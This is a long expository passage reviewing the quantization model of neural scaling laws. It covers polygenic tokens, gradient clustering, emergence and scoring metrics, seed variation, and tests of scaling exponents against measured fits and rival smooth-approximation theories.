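Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual curves by saying that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta each lower a token's loss a little. They take the word from genetics, where a single gene can cause cystic fibrosis but many genes together influence other traits. If larger models only add quanta to those of smaller ones, a token whose loss falls at several model sizes must depend on several quanta.

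Predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists might use one quantum for grammar, another for the topic and a third for a fact about physics. Suppose a model without any of them gives the right word a probability of 1/1,024, which is a loss of 10 bits. If each quantum makes the word eight times more probable, the loss falls to 7 bits, then 4, then 1. If a model family learned the three quanta at well-separated sizes, the curve of loss against model size would look like steady improvement.

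The scaling law still holds after this change, although its derivation assumed monogenic tokens. If each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount wherever it helps, the average loss is still a sum over quanta, weighted by how often each is used, and the unlearned quanta still contribute a power law. If quanta help only in combination, as under the all-parts rule, the same power law holds only once failures are rare.

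Explaining gradual curves this way makes the theory hard to refute, and Michaud himself has worried that it adds epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers used to reconcile the planets' movements with a central Earth. He and his co-authors had already written in 2023 that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. They conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps.

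The loss on a polygenic task that needs two quanta should drop, pause at an intermediate level, and then drop again, rather than just decline gradually. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) observed this pattern in a network trained on 32 artificial tasks. Each task combined its own parity with a parity shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise.

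The loss level at the pause follows from this rule. A network that has learned neither parity can only learn that the answer is 1 three times out of four, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the task's own parity, it can predict the answer with certainty whenever that parity is 0. When that parity is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, and the network can do no better than chance. The loss is then 0 in half of the cases and 1 bit in the other half, for an average of 0.5 bits. In the task that Minniti and colleagues plot, the loss did pause near 0.5 bits, and it collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

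In ordinary text, nobody knows the intermediate levels in advance. Many small steps would also be hard to distinguish from smooth improvement, especially with only seven model sizes.

### Finding quanta by clustering gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta themselves by grouping predictions according to their gradients. A prediction's gradient lists how its loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the same parameters should matter for both, so their gradients should point in similar directions. The gradients should have little in common if the mechanisms are separate.

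They applied this method to the smallest Pythia model, because comparing gradients takes a lot of computation. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 90%, reasoning that failed predictions would not reveal a working mechanism. They also left out many tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. They then calculated the angle between the gradients for every pair of tokens and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

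Many of the groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence, so the group reflected a rule and not just a shared word. Most groups consisted of a single repeated token, but usually in contexts that made it predictable for the same reason.

They repeated the exercise on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and found groups such as these:

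- "time" after "Once upon a"
- a comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later"
- an opening quotation mark after "Her mom said,"
- a noun that the story had mentioned earlier, such as the wagon that a boy gets back

These groups show that gradients carry information about what a model is doing, but they are weak evidence that its knowledge comes in separate units. The algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the data has natural divisions. It also puts each token in exactly one group, as if every token were monogenic, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". Emmy Liu and colleagues also object that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these quanta often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise.

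The choice of tokens also limits the method, because a very small model already predicts all 10,000 of them almost perfectly. Such tokens contribute very little to the average loss, and the sample mostly leaves out whatever distinguishes a model with billions of parameters from one with 19 million.

### The sizes of the groups

The groups allow a rough test of the third hypothesis, that the frequencies with which the model uses quanta follow a power law. If each group corresponds to one quantum, its size should reflect how often the model uses that quantum. With the Pythia models' α of 0.083, the size of the j-th largest group should be proportional to j to the power −1.083. Plotted against rank on logarithmic scales, the sizes should then fall on a line with a slope of about −1.08.

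Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24. They did not know how many groups to ask for, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers of groups and measured the slope of the upper edge of all the resulting curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. Over that range, groups shrink about 12-fold with a slope of −1.08 and about 17-fold with a slope of −1.24.

They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the prediction but also with very different ones. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold would cut the reducible loss by 9% if α were 0.04 and by 64% if it were 0.44.

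A check on the parity task gave a larger error. Michaud and colleagues clustered the gradients of a trained parity network on 10,000 examples. They had set the true slope to −1.4, but the method returned about −1.1. If the method also made the slope 0.3 too shallow for Pythia, the true value there would be about −1.54, and the gap between theory and measurement would grow from 0.16 to 0.46. But the bias may differ in a language model. In simulations with artificial gradients, where they also knew the true slope, the typical error was around 0.2.

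Some of the Pythia curves were also not very straight. The simulations produced similar bends when the artificial gradients were noisy, even though the underlying frequencies followed an exact power law. The method is therefore too imprecise to confirm the predicted frequencies or easily refute them.

### Do sudden gains come from the scoring?

The best-known examples of emergence concern test scores rather than loss. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden gains come from how researchers score the answers.

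Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The model gets the whole answer right with probability p^5, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p). The table compares four imaginary models of increasing size.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Wrong digits per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
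| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one from each model to the next, but the share of fully correct answers barely changes at first and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 sums, the smallest model would most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Performance appeared to jump when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined a list of emergent abilities that another researcher compiled from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules,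 one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires the output to match the target exactly.

Researchers also made an ability seem to emerge suddenly by changing how they scored small image-recognition networks. The networks improved gradually with size, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when success required classifying several images in a row correctly.

None of this directly contradicts the quantization model. The number of wrong digits is averaged over many digits and sums, and such an average should improve smoothly if the quanta behind it are spread out. Scoring also cannot explain a sudden drop in the loss on a single token, because that loss changes continuously with the probability the model gives to the token. But the argument removes a reason for believing in quanta, because a jump in arithmetic scores is not evidence of a discrete step inside the model if a smooth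 improvement in each digit is enough to explain it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo stress that they do not claim language models can never have emergent abilities.

In a January 2026 essay on his website, Michaud replies to this argument by pointing to multiple-choice tasks. The five-digit example doesn't apply to them, because the answer is usually a single letter and there are no probabilities to multiply. All-or-nothing scoring does create a jump on each question, when the right option overtakes the others. But a test score averages over many questions. Unless the questions are very alike, these jumps should happen at different model sizes, and the average should rise gradually. A jump in the whole score therefore needs another explanation.

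One possible explanation is that a multiple-choice score depends on how a model divides its remaining probability among the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. It gets the question wrong. A larger model that gives the right option 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2 gets it right, even though its loss on the right answer is the same. This makes scores hard to predict from the loss, but it does not explain why many questions should switch from wrong to right at the same model size.

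Results with continuous scores are mixed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replaced the multiple-choice score for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports the opposite result on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

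A skill that every question requires could produce such a tipping point. Before a model's knowledge can improve its MMLU score, the model has to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. In the quantization model, learning that quantum would affect thousands of questions at once. The jump in the score would be real, but it would reflect learning the format more than gaining the knowledge that the test is supposed to measure.

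### Noise, or one skill that some runs learn?

A sudden drop in loss on a single token may also be an accident of training. Pythia models of different sizes come from separate training runs, and some tokens will by chance have a much lower loss in one run than in another. Among 10 million tokens, some of these accidents will look like perfect examples of emergence. If this happened to only one token in 100,000, there would be 100 of them.

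Michaud and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2023. They proposed training several models of each size from different seeds. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. If the average over seeds fell smoothly, the sharp drop in a single run might have been noise.

However, the average loss across runs is not enough to tell whether models learn in discrete steps, so one has to look at the individual runs. Suppose the loss on a token is 4 bits in half of the runs and close to zero in the other half. The average is about 2 bits, the same as if every run had a loss of 2 bits. In the first case, each model has either learned the quantum or not, and only the chance of learning it changes gradually with size. In the second case, every model has made partial progress.

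Michaud has since checked several training seeds and found partial progress on many tokens. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which each token depends on a single quantum and partial progress is therefore impossible. It is compatible with polygenic tokens, which depend on several quanta, because a model may have learned only some of them.

Tests of specific abilities have given more support to the idea that models learn in discrete steps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks got wider, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain width.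 A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen such a jump.

The runs still formed clusters when Rosie Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit of an answer, so the two groups were not an artefact of scoring.

They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they replaced parts of the last layers with random weights and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero because they did not give answers in the right format. With 10%, one group scored close to zero while another reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored at about that level or above.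 In the 10% case, the distribution of the loss on the answers also had two peaks, which a statistical test found very unlikely to be due to chance, while the ordinary training loss had only one peak.

This supports the idea that a model can either have or lack a skill without its average loss showing which. However, the skill in the Qwen experiment was mostly the answer format, and the models were relearning it after the researchers had damaged them. The addition test used longer numbers than those in training, and results on such unfamiliar material often vary more between runs than results on familiar material.

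In a third experiment, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and one based on word order. Most six-layer models followed the structural rule on nearly all test sentences, and some followed the word-order rule instead. The three-layer models formed a single group that got about 70% right. They therefore applied the structural rule inconsistently, although under the quantization model a network should either have a quantum or not. The six-layer models that failed had learned a competing rule rather than simply missing a quantum.

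In the addition and Qwen experiments, models of the same size with the same kind of training data differed in which skills they had. This conflicts with the hypothesis that larger models simply move further down a fixed list of quanta. The hypothesis concerns ideally trained networks, so random variation doesn't refute it, but with such variation, a model's size gives only the probability that it has a particular skill.

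### Breakthroughs beneath a smooth curve

Another way to deal with polygenic tokens is to separate the contributions to each token's loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this with a method called POLCA, which divides the movement of a network's weights during training into directions and estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token.

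POLCA estimates the change in a token's loss mainly by multiplying the slope of the loss along a direction by how far the weights move in that direction. If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.05, the loss falls by about 0.1. POLCA adds a correction for curvature and keeps a running total. Each token then has a separate curve for every direction, so a token that benefits from several skills can show breakthroughs in several curves. The next step is to cluster tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

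Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that added three-digit numbers. The ordinary loss on each token was enough to separate the digit positions, because the model learned them at different times. It did not show whether the model had learned to carry a 1 from one column to the next. The table shows the highest share of carrying examples in any cluster, and the share of clusters whose main change came after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off.

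| Curves used for clustering | Most carrying examples in a cluster | Clusters with a late change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss per token | 51% | 0% |
| Contributions of single weights | 79% | 2% |
| Contributions of POLCA's directions | 97% | 36% |

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one cluster matched a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example, consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some clusters showed abrupt changes along a direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

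The figures reported by Kangaslahti and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that a breakthrough suggests a naturally discrete category, which a model either knows or doesn't know. They define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve bends most sharply, but even a gentle curve has such a point. The 36% therefore measures when changes happened, not how sudden they were.

The method also separates effects that largely cancel out. Along a typical direction, the loss increased on about half of the tokens, and Kangaslahti and colleagues removed these tokens before clustering. In one pair of clusters, the loss sometimes fell on noun phrases that restate the previous noun while it rose on similar phrases that do not, and sometimes the reverse. A sudden improvement on one group of tokens may therefore be offset by a decline on another, with little effect on what the model can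 do.

The carrying skill is the strongest part of the result. Without any prior information about carrying, the method found a nearly pure cluster of carrying examples that was not visible in ordinary loss curves. This shows that one token's loss can combine several separable parts, which is an assumption of the polygenic reply. It is unknown whether this holds for large models, because the method needs many saved versions of a model and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

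Minniti and colleagues tried to rebuild a network from its quanta. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into words, such as 123 into "one hundred twenty three". Using versions of the model saved during training, they estimated how much each update helped each prediction. They then approximated these estimates with a small number of units, each of which applied to a fixed set of predictions and had its own curve over time.

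Minniti and colleagues found 13 candidate quanta. Three gained nearly all their influence before the second saved version of the model, and the other ten gained theirs at separate times between roughly training steps 250 and 1,500. The researchers then built a second model from these units. It had 36% of the transformer's parameters, and its most likely next word matched the transformer's 85% of the time.

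The method did not require step-like timing, because the time curves could take any shape that never went below zero. This makes the step-like timing stronger evidence. The division into units, however, was partly a choice. Each unit had to be either relevant or irrelevant to a prediction, and the number 13 came from a rule for when to stop adding units. A finer version of the analysis had 22. Separate units are also much more plausible for number names, which follow a short set of rules, than for ordinary prose. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on natural language, and they say that complex skills may develop gradually or combine many half-learned routines.

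### Are the features of sparse autoencoders quanta?

Sparse autoencoders offer a different way to divide a language model into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the language model's internal activity with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to dates or to text in French. Like quanta, features are numerous, and each is relevant to only a small share of text.

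A feature, however, is part of what a model represents at some point in its calculations, while a quantum is a piece of knowledge or a procedure that improves predictions. The procedure for adding two numbers might involve features for the digits, the carry and the result, and several other parts of the network that connect them. Features can also be active to different degrees. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of features, like the 400 groups of gradients, is not a count of natural units.

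For the quantization model, the more important question is whether features appear suddenly during training. This is hard to test with ordinary sparse autoencoders, because each dictionary belongs to one version of the model, and a feature in one dictionary may have no clear counterpart in another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) addresses this with a single dictionary that covers several saved versions of a model. A number between 0 and 1 indicates whether a feature belongs mainly to one version or is shared. To estimate how much a feature matters, one can switch it off and measure how much worse the model does on a task.

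If features behaved like quanta, both measures would change abruptly between neighbouring versions and then stay roughly constant. If a feature and its effect on the model's answers grew over many versions, that would look like gradual learning. Even an abrupt change would be ambiguous, because a procedure that uses existing features in a new way could improve predictions without adding a feature to the dictionary. The tools can therefore show when a representation forms, but they cannot identify a quantum on their own.

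### The weak quanta hypothesis

In his January 2026 essay, Michaud favours a more modest version of his theory, which he calls the "weak quanta hypothesis". He concedes that no clean experiment could refute the theory.

The theory excludes hardly any result from language models, because evidence that seems to contradict it can be explained in other ways. If the loss on a token falls gradually, the token may be polygenic. If gradient clusters make no sense or have the wrong sizes, the clustering method may be at fault. If two models of the same size have different skills, one of them may not have trained ideally. Each explanation is reasonable, and some have independent support, such as the carrying skill hidden in the loss on single digits.

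Narrower claims are easier to test, such as whether each of many training runs either learns a particular skill or fails at it. So far, this has held for the addition of long numbers but not for the question rule in three-layer models. Many such results could show how common discrete skills are, though no single one would decide whether everything a language model learns comes in quanta.

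## Do measured scaling laws fit the quantization model?

The quantization model's most precise prediction relates two scaling exponents that researchers can measure on ordinary language models. If the reducible loss falls as N^−α when parameters (N) are scarce, it should fall as D^(−α/(1+α)) when training data (D) is scarce. The data exponent, α/(1+α), should therefore always be smaller than the parameter exponent, α.

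### The exponent test

The Chinchilla formula published by Hoffmann and colleagues has a parameter exponent of 0.34. From that exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value is 0.28.

This fairly good agreement depends on a faulty fit. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the more than 400 training runs from a published figure and refitted the same formula. They got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, but the model predicts 0.26 for data. Under the new fit, ten times more data divides the data term by 2.3 instead of the predicted 1.8.

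The new fit is more trustworthy because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early, as they later confirmed. Their constants also imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new constants imply about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. The standard error of each exponent is about 0.02, so the gap of 0.11 is too large to be due to chance.

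The same conflict appears in how to divide compute between parameters and data. In the quantization model, the two are balanced when they allow the same number of quanta, so D should grow as N^(1+α). With α = 0.35, a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward 7 times the parameters and 14 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best balance in two ways that do not use the formula, and found that parameters and data should each grow about tenfold.

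### Can the model explain the mismatch?

One possible explanation is that networks learn rare skills faster than the model assumes. Large models usually train on each token only once, so more data also means more training steps. In Ziming Liu and colleagues' Domino model, every skill takes the same time to learn and the exponent for steps is α. Under this model, the predicted data exponent would be 0.35, close to the measured 0.37. With the learning times from the parity experiment, it would be 0.32.

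This explanation conflicts with the assumption Michaud and colleagues used to derive their data exponent, that every quantum needs the same number of examples, τ. If the number of quanta grows in proportion to the data, the network must learn each new quantum from fewer examples than the last. With α = 0.35, it would have to learn a quantum ten times further down the list from only 45% as many examples.

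Alternatively, rarer quanta may take up more parameters, which would lower the parameter exponent. Both of Besiroglu's exponents would fit if α were 0.58 and a quantum ten times further down the list needed 4.6 times as many parameters. Nobody has measured how many parameters quanta need in a language model. Allowing that number to vary also lets the quantization model match almost any pair of exponents, so a match would be only weak evidence for it.

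### A joint law for parameters and data

The model's second problem is that it assumes the scarcer resource alone sets the number of quanta, but larger networks learn more from the same text.

The Chinchilla formula does not capture this well either. In general form it is

L = E + A/N^x + B/D^y,

where E is the estimated entropy, and A, B, x and y are fitted constants. Because it adds separate terms for parameters and data, extra data should lower the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one.

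In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues found that extra data helps larger networks more. They trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The networks went through the same text many times, so D counts only distinct tokens here. The researchers fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses on the smaller datasets and used it to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The predicted loss was 0.06 too low for the smallest network and slightly too high for the two largest.

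To derive a joint law from quanta, suppose that the parameters alone would allow n₁ quanta and the data alone n₂. A strict bottleneck sets the number learned, n, to the smaller of these. A smoother rule is 1/n = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Since n₁ is proportional to N, n₂ to D^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss to n^−α, this gives

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α.

Xu and colleagues call this the Quanta law. If n₁ and n₂ are both 1,000, the network learns 500 quanta. A network with ten times the parameters learns 909 from the same data. Under a strict bottleneck, both networks would learn 1,000. If α = 0.35, the larger network could also learn the original 500 quanta from 42% of the data.

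Because the three hypotheses do not fix this rule, Xu and colleagues' own formula, SoftQ, has an extra constant, ρ, for how sharp the bottleneck is:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The formula is the Quanta law when ρ = 1 and gives the strict bottleneck when ρ is very large. When ρ = α, the outer exponent is 1, and the formula becomes a Chinchilla formula with the quantization model's exponents.

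The table compares four formulas by their typical (root-mean-square) error on losses of around 3. The Muennighoff law is an earlier formula that extends the Chinchilla law to repeated data. The last column uses an independent set of training runs from Kim and colleagues.

| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations of size and data | Prediction for 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues' runs |
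|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law does better than Chinchilla's with one fewer constant. This is good evidence that parameters and data interact, but weaker evidence for quanta, because Xu and colleagues did not compare SoftQ with a formula that has the same shape but does not link the exponents.

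The fitted values of α also vary too much to describe how often different skills are needed to predict text. Fitting SoftQ gave an α of 0.14 on the researchers' own runs and 0.59 on Kim and colleagues' runs. Learning ten times as many quanta would divide the reducible loss by 1.4 in the first case and by 3.9 in the second. The estimated entropy also differed, at 0.31 in the first case and 2.44 in the second.

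### Letting the exponents vary

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted a formula that leaves the exponents free:

L = E + (A/N^x + B/D^y)^z.

The reducible loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−xz) when data is plentiful, and with the amount of data D as D^(−yz) when parameters are plentiful. We can therefore use these fits to check the quantization model's prediction, whereas SoftQ assumes that prediction.

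They used two collections of training runs: Farseer, with 404 combinations of model size and data, and their own SK-Grid, with 134. The next table shows the measured exponents and the data exponent that the quantization model would predict from each parameter exponent. "Additive" means the Chinchilla formula, and "coupled" means the new one.

| Training runs and formula | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
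|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, Besiroglu's fit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Farseer, additive | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Farseer, coupled | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| SK-Grid, additive | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| SK-Grid, coupled | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The measured data exponent is higher than predicted in every row. For SK-Grid with the coupled formula, the difference is small enough to be measurement error. For Farseer with the same formula, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which the original model rules out.

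Fitting a different formula to the same runs gives very different exponents. The coupled formula usually predicted held-out losses better. On the largest SK-Grid runs, for example, its average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the additive formula. But none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so a lower estimate of entropy can compensate for a smaller exponent. On Farseer, the estimated entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, though Videau and colleagues do not conclude from this that text is almost perfectly predictable.

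The standard errors of any single fit therefore understate the uncertainty in the exponents. The coupling is also not universal, since on the original Chinchilla measurements the best coupled formula was nearly additive and predicted about as well as Chinchilla's formula.

The quantization model also implies that the best number of tokens per parameter should rise with the computing budget, but the evidence is mixed. The ratio rises in the SK-Grid fit but falls on Farseer, even when Videau and colleagues estimate it from the slopes of the measured losses without assuming a formula.

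### Why larger networks learn rare tasks

The joint laws describe the interaction between parameters and data but don't explain it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that tasks compete for a network's capacity and that small networks forget the rare tasks.

They first analysed a simple network that learns a mixture of regression tasks. Each task has many features, and a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility.

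Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first three features have utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09, and the rare task's first two have 0.15 and 0.04. A network with room for two features learns only the common task's first two, however much data it has, and it needs room for a third before it learns anything about the rare task.

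The Chinchilla formula has a similar implication. With Besiroglu's constants, a network trained with the best balance of parameters and data has about twice the reducible loss that it would have with unlimited data. A network seven times larger, also trained with the best balance, therefore reaches a lower loss than the smaller one could reach on any amount of text. (Huang and colleagues argue this from a parameter exponent of 0.46, which matches neither Chinchilla fit, but the conclusion holds with 0.35 as well.)

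To study forgetting, they repeatedly withheld a rare task for a while and then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. Small networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, because updates for common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept more because they had already learned the common tasks almost completely, so those tasks no longer caused large updates.

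Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, comparison and modular addition, which used 100 arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they did well on examples that were not in the training text. Supplying 100 examples every 100 batches worked less well than supplying one example per batch.

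They also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. The overlap averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely between batches, and was close to zero in the billion-parameter model.

These results support the quantization model's claim that networks learn the most useful things first and that larger networks also learn less useful ones. They are evidence against a fixed τ, because the number of examples a network needs depends on its size and on how the examples are spaced. They do not show that learning is all-or-nothing, because in the regression model a network can learn some of a task's many features without the rest.

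The experiments used invented tasks and did not include very large models or unusually long training runs. Huang and colleagues regard forgetting as one of several reasons larger models learn more.

### Explanations without discrete skills

Power-law loss can also come from approximating a smooth function. A network represents each input as a point in a high-dimensional space, but the points may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. If the correct prediction changes smoothly along this surface, a model can estimate it at a new point from the nearest points it has seen.

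On a surface with d dimensions, the distance to the nearest of D training points shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the prediction error is proportional to this distance and the loss to the square of the error, the loss falls as D^(−2/d). With d = 6, ten times as much data divides the distance by about 1.5 and the loss by about 2.2. The model improves by covering the surface more finely, without acquiring any skill all at once.

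Similarly, if a network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N regions, the loss falls as N^(−2/d). This simple version predicts equal exponents for parameters and data, so it fits Besiroglu's 0.35 and 0.37 better than the quantization model does. But the exponent also depends on how smooth the function is and how the model approximates it, so one cannot infer the dimension of the surface directly from a scaling law.

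Another group of theories uses linear or kernel regression, where the model learns many independent directions in the data. If the importance of these directions follows a power law, so does the loss, even when the model learns each direction gradually. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well such theories represent language models. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) instead derives neural scaling from a chain of statistical laws of language, starting with word frequencies, then the growth of vocabulary as a text gets longer, and then dependence between distant parts of a text. It attributes scaling more to the structure of the data than to the network or its training.

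The strongest recent rival to the quantization model comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). It predicts the scaling exponent from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context.

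A rough calculation shows how these properties could determine an exponent. Suppose the correlation between tokens falls as distance^−g. Random noise in a corpus of D tokens falls as D^(−1/2), so the model can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2g)). If the uncertainty that context beyond a given distance could remove falls as distance^−h, the reducible loss falls as D^(−h/(2g)). With g = 1 and h = 0.5, the data exponent would be 0.25.

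Cagnetta and colleagues report that their formula, which has no adjustable constants, closely matches GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia text. The quantization model needs one measured exponent to predict another. However, their theory covers only the effect of data, not of parameters. It also doesn't exclude quanta, because a model might learn to use longer context in many small jumps.

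### Brill's percolation model

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) treats quanta and the data manifold as two cases of one model. It applies percolation to regions of the data, which can join into clusters. What a network learns about one point in a cluster helps with neighbouring points, but not with other clusters.

Below the percolation threshold, the data consists of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Brill identifies these clusters with quanta. Larger clusters affect more predictions, so a model gains most by learning the largest ones first. Above the threshold, one connected cluster dominates, and the main task is to approximate a function on the manifold it forms. Both cases lead to power-law scaling.

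The clusters below the threshold are surfaces with few dimensions. A network could therefore learn a cluster gradually, by covering it more finely, so separate subtasks in the data do not guarantee sudden learning. Brill tested the theory with regression models on artificial data from percolation simulations. The results support the mathematics but do not establish which case describes natural language.

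### Which measurements could decide?

Suppose measured excess entropy falls as D^−0.25. Quanta with α = 1/3 would produce this law, and so would a smooth function on an eight-dimensional manifold or a suitable regression model that learns every direction gradually. In each theory, ten times as much data cuts excess entropy by a factor of 1.8. We can't tell from the average loss whether a few predictions improved a lot or many improved a little.

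A better test would measure what each theory starts from: for the quantization model, how often each quantum is used; for smooth approximation, the dimension of the manifold; and for Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the correlations between tokens. Researchers could then train models on texts that differ in only one of these and see whether the exponent changes as predicted. Measuring how often quanta are used would require a more accurate method than gradient clustering.

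Experiments that vary both the number of parameters and the amount of data can rule out a strict bottleneck or a purely additive formula, but they cannot show that skills are discrete, because smooth theories can also include an interaction between parameters and data.

Huang and colleagues' method of inserting tasks could test discreteness more directly. Researchers would insert many tasks at different frequencies and train several networks of each size from different random starting points. If the quantization model is right, each network should either learn a simple task or fail at it, and the number of examples needed to learn it should not depend on how rare the task is. If most networks learn such tasks partly and improve steadily with more examples, a smooth theory would explain the results better.
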